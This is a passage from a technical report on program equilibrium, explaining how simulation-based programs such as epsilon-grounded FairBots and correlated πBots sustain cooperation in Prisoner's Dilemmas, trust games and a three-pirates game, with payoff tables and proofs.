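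The numerator is the player's margin. With no margin, ε would have to be 0, and the two programs would simulate each other forever. A grim trigger in a repeated game with discount factor 1 − ε has the same bound, because the probability of getting M equals the weight of the first round in the repeated game.

In Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility, only one of the two programs needs a positive ε, because one program that can stop is enough to end the chain of simulations. If player 1's program has ε = 0, player 2 gets only m by submitting DefectBot, so player 2 needs no margin to be deterred from constant defection. Player 1 still needs one.

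Two ε-grounded FairBots need many simulations when mutual cooperation pays only slightly more than mutual defection. In Oesterheld's interview example, each player either keeps $1 or gives the other player $3. If the gift is instead worth g dollars, mutual cooperation pays g, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays g + 1, so ε can be at most (g − 1)/g without making defection profitable. At that value, the two programs run an average of 1/(g − 1) simulations, which is 0.5 for a gift of $3, 10 for $1.10 and 100 for $1.01.

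### Defecting only occasionally

A program that randomises can sometimes be a more profitable deviation than DefectBot. A deviating program receives the same input in the real game and in a simulation, so it can't tell which one it is in. But the two runs use separate random draws, so the program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

Suppose it defects with probability q each time it runs. Player 1's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and in the running game the deviator's average payoff is

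3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

For very small q, the last term is negligible, so a player gains by deviating if 3ε − 1 is positive. If ε is at most 1/3, neither term that contains q can be positive, and no player can gain by deviating. The bound is therefore 1/3 instead of 1/2.

With ε = 0.4, for example, DefectBot earns 2.6, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.017.

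Occasional defection is harder to deter because punishment lowers the deviator's payoff less. Defecting against a cooperator always gains 2. Punishment lowers DefectBot's payoff from 5 to 1, but a program that rarely defects is usually cooperating when it is punished, so its payoff falls only from 3 to 0. A grim trigger in a repeated game doesn't have this weakness, because it responds to what the player actually did.

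With s for the sucker's payoff, the bound for rare defections is

ε ≤ 1 − (M − v)/(v − s),

which no positive ε satisfies in some games where mutual cooperation does pay more than the minimax.

The two bounds coincide in the game with gifts of $3, which has the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma in Oesterheld's note. Defecting in this game raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's defection always lowers it by 3. Both bounds are therefore 2/3, the value Oesterheld gives.

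### Which programs cooperate with one another

Programs that don't require an exact copy would still be of limited use if each kind cooperated only with its own kind. Oesterheld's note shows that the main kinds cooperate with each other. It covers the ε-grounded FairBot, the proof-based FairBot, PrudentBot, and CIMCIC, a program by Critch, Dennis and Russell. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is easy to prove against a copy of itself, because both halves of the implication are then the same statement.

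Any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium if ε is small enough, with one condition for PrudentBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

The proof for FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot uses Löb's theorem again. The ε-grounded program either cooperates unconditionally or copies FairBot's action, so it cooperates for certain if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded program does. So if the ε-grounded program's cooperation is provable, that program does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

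When one player uses FairBot and the other uses an ε-grounded program, each player's incentive depends on the other's program. Only the player facing the ε-grounded program needs a margin, which must be large enough for that value of ε.

PrudentBot needs modifying because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with the ε-grounded program if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, it defects, and the player with the ε-grounded program averages 1 − ε in the running game, slightly below the minimax payoff of 1 that FairBot would have secured.

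### Other games and more players

Oesterheld's 2018 method also works beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. It converts a strategy for any two-player repeated game into a program, provided the strategy depends only on the opponent's last action. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and plays the strategy's response to the simulated action. The program is as exploitable as the original strategy.

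However, one simulated action provides little evidence about whether a player has deviated. If the intended outcome has player 2 cooperating half the time, even a program that follows the plan will defect in half of all simulations, so a single defection does not show that player 2 has deviated. Cooper and colleagues found that these programs cannot achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players.

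Proof-based programs have a different difficulty in games with several cooperative outcomes, because the players must settle on one of them. Barasz and colleagues left these games, and games with more than two players, as an open problem. They thought it would be much harder for three programs to agree on how to divide a prize by majority vote than for two to agree to cooperate.

As Oesterheld notes, none of these approaches proves Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. Simulation becomes difficult with just three. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new ones. With ε = 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the expected number of simulations at the tenth level is about 357, and the process may never end. A program could instead simulate one randomly chosen opponent, but if that opponent defects in the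 simulation, the program can't determine whether the opponent deviated or was punishing the third player.

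## Three or more players with shared randomness, 2024 to 2025

Programs that decide by simulating one another can sustain cooperation among three or more players if they all read the same sequence of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for this setting in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025. It shows that, with any number of players, all payoffs that are feasible with correlation and strictly individually rational are equilibrium payoffs of these programs.

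Tennenholtz's theorem also covers any number of players, but his construction requires programs to be exact copies. A simulation-based program treats two programs the same if they behave the same, so differences in spacing or wording don't matter. Nobody has formally defined this robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who visited the paper's conference poster found this strange. Oesterheld describes robustness as an intuitive notion that many people find compelling.

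### A game that needs two punishers

Cooper and colleagues introduce the problem with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes nobody's payoff, or punish one of the others by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other one. The payoffs below are in the order of the players:

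| | 2: C, 3: C | 2: D, 3: C | 2: C, 3: D | 2: D, 3: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 3, 11 | 0, 8, 8 |
| **Player 1: punish 2** | 6, 3, 9 | 3, 8, 6 | 3, 0, 14 | 0, 5, 11 |
| **Player 1: punish 3** | 6, 9, 3 | 3, 14, 0 | 3, 6, 8 | 0, 11, 5 |

Mutual cooperation gives everyone 6. Player 1's minimax payoff is 0, because players 2 and 3 can both defect and player 1's action doesn't affect player 1's own payoff.

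Player 2 always does better by defecting, which yields 8 instead of 3. If the others keep cooperating, player 2 gets 11. Player 3 can reduce this to 8 by defecting too, and player 1 can reduce it to 5 by also punishing player 2. Player 2's minimax payoff is therefore 5, and so is player 3's, since the two players have symmetric roles in the game.

Either punishment alone leaves player 2 with 8, which is more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. If player 1 had no punishing actions, the minimax payoffs of players 2 and 3 would be 8, and no program equilibrium could give them only 6. With both punishments, mutual cooperation gives each of them 1 more than their minimax payoff. But player 1 must punish the right player, because whatever player 1 takes from one of them goes to the other.

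### Why the 2019 program fails

If Oesterheld's ε-grounded programs each simulate two opponents, the simulations multiply and may never end. Let h be the probability that such a program halts. It halts if it acts immediately, which has probability ε, or if both of its simulations halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

For ε below 1/2, the solution h = ε/(1 − ε) applies. With ε = 0.1, the program halts with probability 1/9.

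Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this problem, and in some games it is enough. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2. Every program copies the action of a random opponent. If player 1 always defects instead and ε = 0.1, each of the others defects about 82% of the time, either because it simulated player 1 or because it simulated the other copier and saw it defect. Player 1 gains 1 from its own defection but loses about 1.64 from theirs. The copiers don't need to know who defected first, since defecting hurts everyone else.

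They do in the game with targeted punishments. Suppose ε is tiny, players 2 and 3 simulate each other, and player 1 simulates one of them at random and punishes that player if it defects. If player 2 always defects, player 3 responds by defecting. Player 1 then finds a defection whichever player it simulates, so it punishes each of them half the time. These punishments cancel out, so player 2 gets 8.

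To bring player 2 down to 6 and deter player 3, player 1 would have to simulate each of them at least five times out of six. Cooper and colleagues show that the opposite rule, where player 1 punishes the player it did not simulate, also fails.

### Agreeing on a round

Their solution is a program that simulates an entire repeated game. They call it the correlated ε-grounded πBot, where π is its policy, a rule that chooses an action in response to a history of play. The program works as follows:

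1. It counts the numbers in the shared sequence that come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds.
2. If T is 0, it plays its policy's opening action.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, in each earlier round. For round 1 it deletes the first T numbers from the sequence that it passes to them, for round 2 it deletes the first T − 1, and so on until it deletes only one.
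4. Its policy then chooses an action in response to the simulated history.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.42, 0.77, 0.31, 0.06. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T = 3 and the real programs act as if they were in round 4. To work out what happened in round 1, each one runs all the programs on a sequence that begins with 0.06, and the simulated programs act immediately. For round 2, the sequence begins 0.31, 0.06, so the simulated programs first work out what happened in round 1. For round 3, it begins 0.77, 0.31, 0.06.

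Each simulation has fewer rounds before it than the program that started it, so simulations can be nested at most T deep and the programs halt with probability 1. They halt even if the players choose different values of ε, and also against many other programs, including constant ones.

Players can use the complete history to determine whom to punish. In the three-player game, they can cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated in every earlier round. If player 2 defects first, player 3 defects in all later rounds and player 1 punishes player 2. Player 3's defections come after player 2's, so player 1 doesn't mistake them for the original offence.

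A simulated program can't tell that it is in a simulation. If its sequence begins 0.31, 0.06, it can work out that it is in round 2, but it can't tell whether another program has deleted numbers from the front. The program is like a player in a repeated game who knows how many rounds have passed but not whether this one is the last.

### Private draws and stored results

Each program also has a private random sequence. If player 2's program decides by a private coin toss, the other programs have to simulate that toss with their own random numbers. Player 1's program might simulate a defection while player 3's program simulates cooperation, which would leave the two programs with different histories.

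Cooper and colleagues therefore hide such actions. When a simulated program reads its private random numbers, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action. All the programs then see the same history, and their policies can treat the symbol as a deviation. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program's output depends on its private numbers, so the rule applies whenever the program reads them.

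This removes the advantage of defecting only occasionally, which was profitable against the two-player program for some values of ε. If a deviator tosses a private coin, the special symbol appears in the history. If it uses the shared numbers instead, every program gets the same result. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the upper limit on ε therefore rises from 1/3 back to 1/2, the value for a grim trigger.

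Running time is another problem. With three players and T = 3, a program that starts every simulation from scratch runs 63 of them, and with T = 10 it runs more than a million. Each additional round multiplies the number of simulations by four but is only a tenth less likely if ε is 0.1, so the average number of simulations is infinite even though the programs always halt.

But most of these simulations are duplicates. There are only three programs to simulate in each round, so T = 3 requires 9 different simulations and T = 10 requires 30. If the programs store and reuse each result (memoisation), they need an average of 27 simulations when ε = 0.1. Cooper and colleagues prove that with memoisation the average running time is finite, and that it is polynomial in 1/ε if the policies run in polynomial time.

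### From rounds to payoffs

The players play the base game only once, in the round that the shared sequence selects. The probability that t rounds come before that round is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ, which is also the weight that a repeated game with discount factor 1 − ε gives to the round after the first t. Each player's expected payoff in the program game therefore equals the discounted average payoff in the repeated game.

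Cooper and colleagues prove that this holds when all players but one submit these programs and the remaining player submits any program that halts against them. The deviator's program is therefore equivalent to some strategy in the repeated game, so deviating can benefit the player in the program game only if that strategy would do so in the repeated game.

Shared randomness also widens the range of feasible outcomes. In the fight-or-relinquish game for two players, Tennenholtz's programs could give each player at most 3.125, because they randomise separately. The new programs can give each player exactly 5 by following a fixed list of who fights alone in each round. With ε = 0.1, alternating turns would give 5.26 to whoever starts and 4.74 to the other. The list could instead have player 1 fight in rounds 1, 4, 6 and 7, and player 2 in rounds 2, 3 and 5. It continues by letting player 1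 fight whenever player 1 needs to average at least 5 over the remaining rounds. Both programs count the same T, so they agree on whose turn it is.

The folk theorem requires a strict margin because these programs have access only to earlier rounds. A program that first defects in round 4 gains if round 4 is the real one.

Let v be a player's intended payoff, m the minimax payoff and M the highest payoff the player can get anywhere in the game. The proof has three steps:

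1. Choose a positive number d that is less than half of every player's margin, so that v > m + 2d.
2. Take a fixed list of actions whose discounted average is exactly v, and whose average from any round onwards is at least v − d. A lemma that Fudenberg and Maskin published in 1991 guarantees such a list if ε is small enough. In the fighting game above, the averages from any round onwards stay between 4.4 and 5.6.
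3. Punish the first player who departs from the list, or who randomises privately, at the minimax level forever.

From any round onwards, a player who follows the list averages more than m + d. A player who deviates gets at most M in that round and m afterwards, for an average of at most m + ε(M − m). Deviating therefore brings no gain if

ε ≤ d/(M − m).

With no margin, there is no positive d to choose, and the argument fails.

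Although the players can correlate their intended actions, m is the minimax payoff against punishers who randomise independently. The deviator's program also reads the shared sequence, so the punishers gain nothing by using it to correlate their punishment. Their programs can use private draws instead. The special symbol then hides their later actions, but this doesn't matter because the history already shows who deviated.

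Cooper and colleagues add that no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, since the player could submit a program that plays a minimax strategy. This argument does not always work with three or more players, because there may be no single strategy that guarantees that payoff. A better argument uses the repeated game. In each round, the randomness in the other players' actions is either visible to all or private to one of them. A player who knows their policies can best-respond to these separate private draws in every round, and so get at least the minimax payoff.

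### The three pirates

The second example is a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate (C), defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share (D), or hire a lawyer (L). If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing, because the defectors drop the remaining gold in the sea. If only one pirate hires a lawyer, the lawyer can't stop defectors, and that pirate pays 1 gold piece if nobody defects. If two or more pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does.

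| | Pirate 3: C | Pirate 3: D | Pirate 3: L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pirate 1: C, pirate 2: C** | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 14 | 10, 10, 9 |
| **Pirate 1: C, pirate 2: D** | 0, 14, 0 | 0, 14, 14 | 0, 14, 0 |
| **Pirate 1: C, pirate 2: L** | 10, 9, 10 | 0, 0, 14 | 9, 9, 9 |
| **Pirate 1: D, pirate 2: C** | 14, 0, 0 | 14, 0, 14 | 14, 0, 0 |
| **Pirate 1: D, pirate 2: D** | 14, 14, 0 | 14, 14, 0 | 14, 14, 0 |
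| **Pirate 1: D, pirate 2: L** | 14, 0, 0 | 14, 0, 14 | 9, 9, 9 |
| **Pirate 1: L, pirate 2: C** | 9, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 14 | 9, 9, 9 |
| **Pirate 1: L, pirate 2: D** | 0, 14, 0 | 0, 14, 14 | 9, 9, 9 |
| **Pirate 1: L, pirate 2: L** | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |

Cooper and colleagues note that each pirate's minimax payoff is at most 9, which is enough to show that cooperation is strictly individually rational. The exact values are 9 for pirates 1 and 2 and 0 for pirate 3. Defecting gives pirate 1 a payoff of 9 if both of the others hire lawyers and 14 otherwise, so the others can hold pirate 1 to 9 but no lower. The same is true of pirate 2, who is always among the first two defectors. If pirates 1 and 2 both defect, pirate 3 gets nothing whether cooperating, defecting or hiring a lawyer.

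Cooper and colleagues propose programs that sustain cooperation without this harsher punishment. Each program cooperates as long as everyone has cooperated in all earlier rounds, and otherwise hires a lawyer. A deviator gains at most 4 if the real game falls in the round where they first deviate, and loses at least 1 if it falls in a later round. A later round is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely, so deviating brings no expected gain if ε is at most 1/5. At ε = 0.1, for example, the real game is nine times as likely to fall in a later round.

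This punishment requires shared randomness. One lawyer achieves nothing, so both of the other pirates must react in the same round. Their programs can do this because they read the same random sequence and so see the same history.

Pirate 3's low minimax payoff matters for other outcomes that the theorem covers. Suppose pirates 1 and 2 defect 90% of the time while pirate 3 cooperates, and all three cooperate the rest of the time. The average payoffs are 13.6, 13.6 and 1, which are strictly individually rational. Hiring lawyers would not deter pirate 3 from deviating, since it would raise pirate 3's payoff to 9. The programs therefore have to hire lawyers if pirate 1 or 2 deviates, but defect if pirate 3 does.

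The three pirates also may not all want an agreement to cooperate. The base game has Nash equilibria in which pirates 1 and 2 defect and get 14 each, and another in which everyone hires a lawyer and gets 9. All three do better by cooperating than by hiring lawyers, but pirates 1 and 2 would each get 4 less than when they both defect.

### One simulation for everyone to watch

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), an earlier paper co-written by two of the same researchers, also turns a one-shot game into a simulated repeated game. In it, a hypothetical device simulates all the players together and shows them the result before they act.

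A single simulation would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have just watched one know that they are in the real game and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. The device therefore has to be recursive, with simulated players also watching a simulation before they act. To keep the recursion from going on forever, the device rejects each request with a small probability, such as 1%. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real interaction corresponds to the last round.

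After watching any number of simulations, a player has a 1% chance of being in the real game and a 99% chance of being in a simulation that others will watch. In the running example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with grim triggers, a player who defects gains 2 in the real game and loses 2 in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game whose discount factor is the probability of running another simulation. They obtain the same folk theorem, again for payoffs strictly above the minimax.

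The theorem also covers unfair outcomes. For example, one player might demand to defect against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. With a refusal probability of 1%, the first player then gets about 3.21 in the running game and the second gets about 2.69. The second player accepts because refusing would lead to permanent punishment and a payoff of about 1. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if everyone prefers the result to the outcome without it, since each player has to agree to act through an agent that the device can simulate.

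Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as roughly a decentralised version of this device, because each program runs the simulations itself. Somebody has to run the device, but all the players watch the same simulation, including the results of private coin tosses, so nothing has to be hidden. The players also don't need to read each other's code.

In an example by Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob will each give generously to a charity if the other does. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Each sends her a program that takes the amounts from any earlier simulations and outputs a donation. Cecile runs the programs recursively and pays what the top-level programs output. The programs' only input is a list of numbers, which doesn't reveal whether a run is a simulation or the real donation. If the programs instead made the payments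 through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems for the simulations.

### Making the shared sequence

Players without a trusted third party could create the shared sequence themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random seed in their program, as in a jointly controlled lottery. The programs combine the seeds and use the result to generate the sequence.

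But a seed of finite length can produce only finitely many sequences, so T has a maximum value. A program that knew it had reached this value would know that it was not in a simulation, and could defect safely. Kovarik and colleagues show that, in the joint simulation game, a fixed limit on the number of simulations has the same effect as a known last round in a repeated game. If the device can run at most three simulations, each with probability 0.8, the four possible rounds have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect in the last round, and therefore in all the earlier ones.

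Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this hard to exploit in practice, since a player would have to compute an enormous number of sequences to find the highest value of T. Longer seeds also shrink the possible gain towards zero, because the programs almost never reach the last round.

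## Strict individual rationality without shared randomness

When programs can't read a shared random sequence, some outcomes that give every player more than their minimax payoff are not equilibria of simulation-based programs. Cooper and colleagues prove this in the second half of their paper, where each program has only private random numbers. The problem arises only for programs that rely on simulation, since Tennenholtz's programs also randomise privately but can sustain every such outcome that is feasible without correlation.

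### Separate simulated histories

The program for this setting, the uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot, works almost exactly like the one for shared randomness, except that it reads its own private sequence and passes that sequence, with numbers deleted from the front, to every program it simulates. The programs still halt with probability 1, and storing results still keeps the average running time finite.

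Each program's simulated history is internally consistent, so it still shows who deviated first. But the other programs draw different random numbers. When pirate 2's program finds that pirate 1 defects, pirate 3's program may find that everyone cooperates, or may act immediately without simulating anyone.

On AXRP, Oesterheld calls these histories "complete fiction". He imagines two players who want to deter a third, Alice. In one player's simulation, both have caught Alice defecting and are punishing her together, while in the other's, everyone is cooperating. So in the real game, the first player punishes Alice alone.

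### How pirate 1 profits

In the game with three pirates, mutual cooperation gives each pirate 10, and the highest minimax payoff is 9. With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain cooperation by threatening to hire lawyers, which works only if two pirates do so at the same time.

Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can submit a program that finds the first number below ε, then defects if the next number is below 3/4 and cooperates otherwise.

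Suppose ε is 0.1 and pirate 2's sequence begins 0.42, 0.77, 0.31, 0.06, 0.58. Pirate 2's program simulates three earlier rounds, deleting one, two or three numbers from the front. The 0.58 still follows the 0.06 each time, so the simulated pirate 1 defects in all three rounds. With 0.91 in place of 0.58, it would cooperate in all three. A program that drew a new number for each round would be easier to detect, because a long history would almost certainly contain a defection. Pirate 1's program reuses one number, so it can defect with probability 3/4 while each of the other programs detects this with probability at most 3/4.

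Pirate 1's real action depends on pirate 1's own sequence. Whether pirate 1 defects, whether pirate 2 notices and whether pirate 3 notices are therefore independent of each other. If ε is negligible, the others have two responses to consider:

- **Hiring lawyers.** Both do so with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise there is at most one lawyer, who can't stop anyone, so pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, an average of 13. The overall average is 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10¾.
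- **Defecting.** Pirate 1 is always among the first two defectors and so still gets 14 from every defection. When pirate 1 cooperates, the payoff is 10 if neither of the others defects, which has probability 1/16, and 0 otherwise. The overall average is 3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 = 10 21/32.

Both averages are above 10, so pirate 1 gains by deviating. Combining the responses doesn't help the others, because once one of them defects, the other's choice makes no difference to pirate 1, who still gets at least a weighted average of the two figures. A larger ε doesn't help either, since the programs then act more often without simulating anyone.

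Pirate 1 has to choose the frequency carefully, as these average payoffs show:

| Probability that pirate 1 defects | Others respond with lawyers | Others respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 1/2 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 3/4 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 14.00 |

Lawyers deter pirate 1 from always defecting, and the threat to defect deters pirate 1 from defecting occasionally. Neither deters pirate 1 from defecting with a probability between about 0.69 and 0.88.

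The minimax payoff of 9 requires both punishers to act every time. Here they often act alone, and they sometimes punish pirate 1 when pirate 1 is cooperating.

### A test for every frequency of deviation

Cooper and colleagues generalize this deviation into a test. Let s be the players' intended strategies. Player i's program follows sᵢ with probability 1 − q and plays some other strategy dᵢ with probability q. Each other player j follows sⱼ with probability 1 − q and punishes with probability q. The punishment can depend on the action that results from player j's simulation, and Pⱼ(dᵢ) is the average punishment when those actions come from dᵢ.

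Proposition 2 gives a necessary condition. If uncorrelated ε-grounded πBots sustain the outcome in equilibrium, its payoffs must be feasible without correlation, and every player i must satisfy

uᵢ(s) ≥ min over P of [ max over q and dᵢ of uᵢ((1 − q)sᵢ + q dᵢ, (1 − q)sⱼ + q Pⱼ(dᵢ) for each j ≠ i) ].

The other players need punishments that make deviating unprofitable at every frequency q, even though each of them notices the deviation only with probability q, independently of the others. For q = 1, this requires only that player i get at least the minimax payoff, and the additional restrictions come from lower frequencies.

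The proof uses the same trick as pirate 1's program. The deviator's program reads the number after the first one below ε. If that number is below q, the program uses it to choose an action from dᵢ. Anyone who simulates the program finds the same action in every round.

Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition, which is only slightly stronger. Deviating with frequency q must cost the deviator at least λq, for some positive λ, so the right-hand side of the inequality becomes

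min over P of [ max over q and dᵢ of uᵢ(…) + λq ].

The proposition as stated in the paper subtracts λq, but the proof requires adding it. Like the margin in the folk theorem for shared randomness, λ covers the small losses that arise because ε can't be zero.

In the equilibrium that proves Proposition 1, each program follows a fixed list of actions, one per round, which produces the intended mixture on average. Any deviation from the list appears in the simulated history. As ε shrinks, the probability of detecting a deviation approaches q.

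The list also lets two players enforce a mixed strategy, which Oesterheld's 2018 program often could not do. Cooper and colleagues give a trust game in which player 1 has $3 to keep or send. Money sent to player 2 doubles to $6, and player 2 returns either $2 or $4:

| | Player 2: return $2 | Player 2: return $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: keep** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1: send** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

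Suppose player 1 always sends the money, and player 2 returns $4 in odd rounds and $2 in even rounds. With ε = 0.1, player 1 averages about $3.05 and player 2 about $2.95. Player 1's program keeps the money if it finds that the previous round was odd and player 2 returned only $2 in it. If player 2 replaces a share q of this behaviour with returning $2, player 2's average falls by about 2q + q² when ε is small. The 2018 program can't punish this deviation without also punishing the plan, because it has no list to compare against.

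### Rare deviations

When q is very small, two players almost never depart from the plan in the same game. Only three cases then matter: everyone follows the plan, the deviator alone departs from it, or one punisher alone departs from it. Cooper and colleagues use this to derive Corollary 2, which says that uncorrelated ε-grounded πBots can't sustain the outcome if, for some player i and some deviation dᵢ,

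[uᵢ(dᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] + Σ over j ≠ i of [ min over pⱼ of uᵢ(pⱼ, s₋ⱼ) − uᵢ(s) ] > 0.

The first bracket is what player i gains by deviating while everyone else follows the plan. Each term in the sum is the change in player i's payoff when player j alone punishes and everyone else, including player i, follows the plan. A punishment that needs two players adds nothing to the sum, because the two would almost never carry it out together.

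The corollary excludes mutual cooperation in some Prisoner's Dilemmas, though Cooper and colleagues don't apply it to one. Suppose the payoffs are 9 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4, which is 3 more than the minimax payoff of 1. But defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff by 5, and a punisher who defects against a cooperator lowers the cooperator's payoff by only 4. The two changes sum to (9 − 4) + (0 − 4) = 1, which is positive, so these programs can't sustain mutual cooperation.

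If one player defects with probability q and the other responds by defecting, independently and also with probability q, the deviator averages

4(1 − q)² + 9q(1 − q) + 0 × (1 − q)q + 1 × q² = 4 + q − 4q².

A player who defects one time in eight gets 4.0625, while a player who always defects gets 1. The margin of 3 deters constant but not occasional defection.

For two players choosing between cooperating and defecting, mutual cooperation fails this test whenever the temptation and sucker's payoffs sum to more than twice the reward for mutual cooperation. Here 9 + 0 is more than 2 × 4. In the report's running example, 5 + 0 is less than 2 × 3, and the deviator averages 3 − q − q², so these programs sustain mutual cooperation. The same comparison determines whether any positive ε can deter rare defections from the 2018 program.

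In the game with payoffs 9, 4, 1 and 0, the players can do slightly better than mutual cooperation if each defects independently one time in five, which gives both an average of 4.04. This outcome meets the sufficient condition, because replacing a share q of the plan with defection lowers the deviator's average payoff by at least 0.48q if the other program responds by defecting.

The highest equal average, 4.0625, occurs when each player defects one time in eight. This outcome falls between the two propositions. A player who deviates by defecting more loses about 3q² and so never gains, but for any positive λ the loss is less than λq when q is small enough.

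### When payoffs add up

Punishers don't need to coordinate if payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms, one for each player's action. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are correlated, so two punishments reduce a deviator's average payoff by the same amount whether they occur together or in different runs of the game.

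By Theorem 7, when payoffs are additively separable, uncorrelated ε-grounded πBots can sustain all payoffs that are strictly individually rational and feasible without correlation. Each program's action, taken by itself, has the same distribution as a player's last action in a corresponding repeated game. The joint distribution of actions can differ, but this doesn't affect average payoffs when they are additively separable.

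The three-player game with targeted punishments is an example. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting from mutual cooperation, and each of the two punishments takes away 3. If player 2 defects with probability q, each of the others notices with probability at least q(1 − ε), so player 2's gain is at most

5q − (3 + 3)q(1 − ε) = q(6ε − 1).

This is negative if ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.1, a player 2 who always defects averages 5.6 instead of 6. Each punishment takes 3 from player 2 even without the other, so it doesn't matter that the punishers sometimes act alone. In the pirates' game, by contrast, a single lawyer takes nothing from a defector.

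Oesterheld's game in which each player keeps $1 or gives the other $3 is also separable. Its temptation and sucker's payoffs (4 and 0) have the same sum as its payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection (3 and 1). Corollary 2 cannot exclude mutual cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma with this property, because mutual cooperation gives each player more than mutual defection.

### Simulating the same player twice

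A program can sometimes detect rare deviations by taking several independent samples of the other player's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues show this with a second trust game, in which player 2 either keeps all $6 or returns $4:

| | Player 2: greedy | Player 2: fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: keep** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1: send** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

If player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4, they get $4 and $2, which exceed their minimax payoffs of $3 and $0. But player 2 can gain $4 by being greedy, and player 1 can take away only $2 by keeping the money, so by Corollary 2 uncorrelated ε-grounded πBots can't sustain this outcome. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, and player 1 independently notices and keeps the money with probability q, player 2 averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. At q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning $4.

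Other simulation-based programs can sustain it. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair. Player 1 submits one that simulates player 2's program twice, on separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations are fair. A player 2 who is greedy with probability q then receives the money with probability (1 − q)² and averages

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never more than 2. At q = 1/4, the average is now about 1.69. Player 1 has no reason to deviate either, because 4 is the highest payoff in the game for player 1.

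The two programs halt because player 2's never simulates anyone. Oesterheld remarks that in such a case player 1 could run 10,000 simulations.

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) study games in which one player can simulate the other but can't predict the other's random choices. They find that this kind of simulation no longer benefits both players in every trust game, though it can help if the simulating player can choose how much to trust.

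### The limit for all simulation-based programs

Repeated sampling restores cooperation in the trust game, but Theorem 8 shows that no program in a broad class, the simulationist programs, can restore it among the pirates. Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and runs them only against the submitted programs or other simulationist programs.

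The second restriction prevents player 1's program from comparing texts indirectly. Without it, player 1's program could run player 2's program against a third program that checks player 2's text. If player 2's program copies its opponent's action, its output would reveal the result of that check.

The theorem also assumes that the programs still halt if one player switches to a program that halts on every input where the original did. This excludes programs that punish a wrong action by running forever.

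The proof assigns each program a depth, the largest number of simulations it nests inside one another for a given draw of random numbers. A program that acts immediately has depth 0. A deviator's program can run the original program, measure its depth, and deviate only if the depth is at least some number t. Another program can notice the deviation only if its own depth is at least t + 1, because a program of lower depth simulates the deviator only at depths below t, where nothing has changed. By Theorem 8, no such deviation is profitable in any equilibrium of simulationist programs.

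For the pirates, let t be the largest number such that pirate 1's program has depth at least t with probability at least 3/4. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever the depth is at least t, which happens with probability p. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 gets at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, so they must respond with lawyers.

Let d be the probability that pirate 2's program is deep enough to notice. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 1 loses 1 only when pirate 2 hires one too, and otherwise gains 4 from each defection. To deter pirate 1, they need

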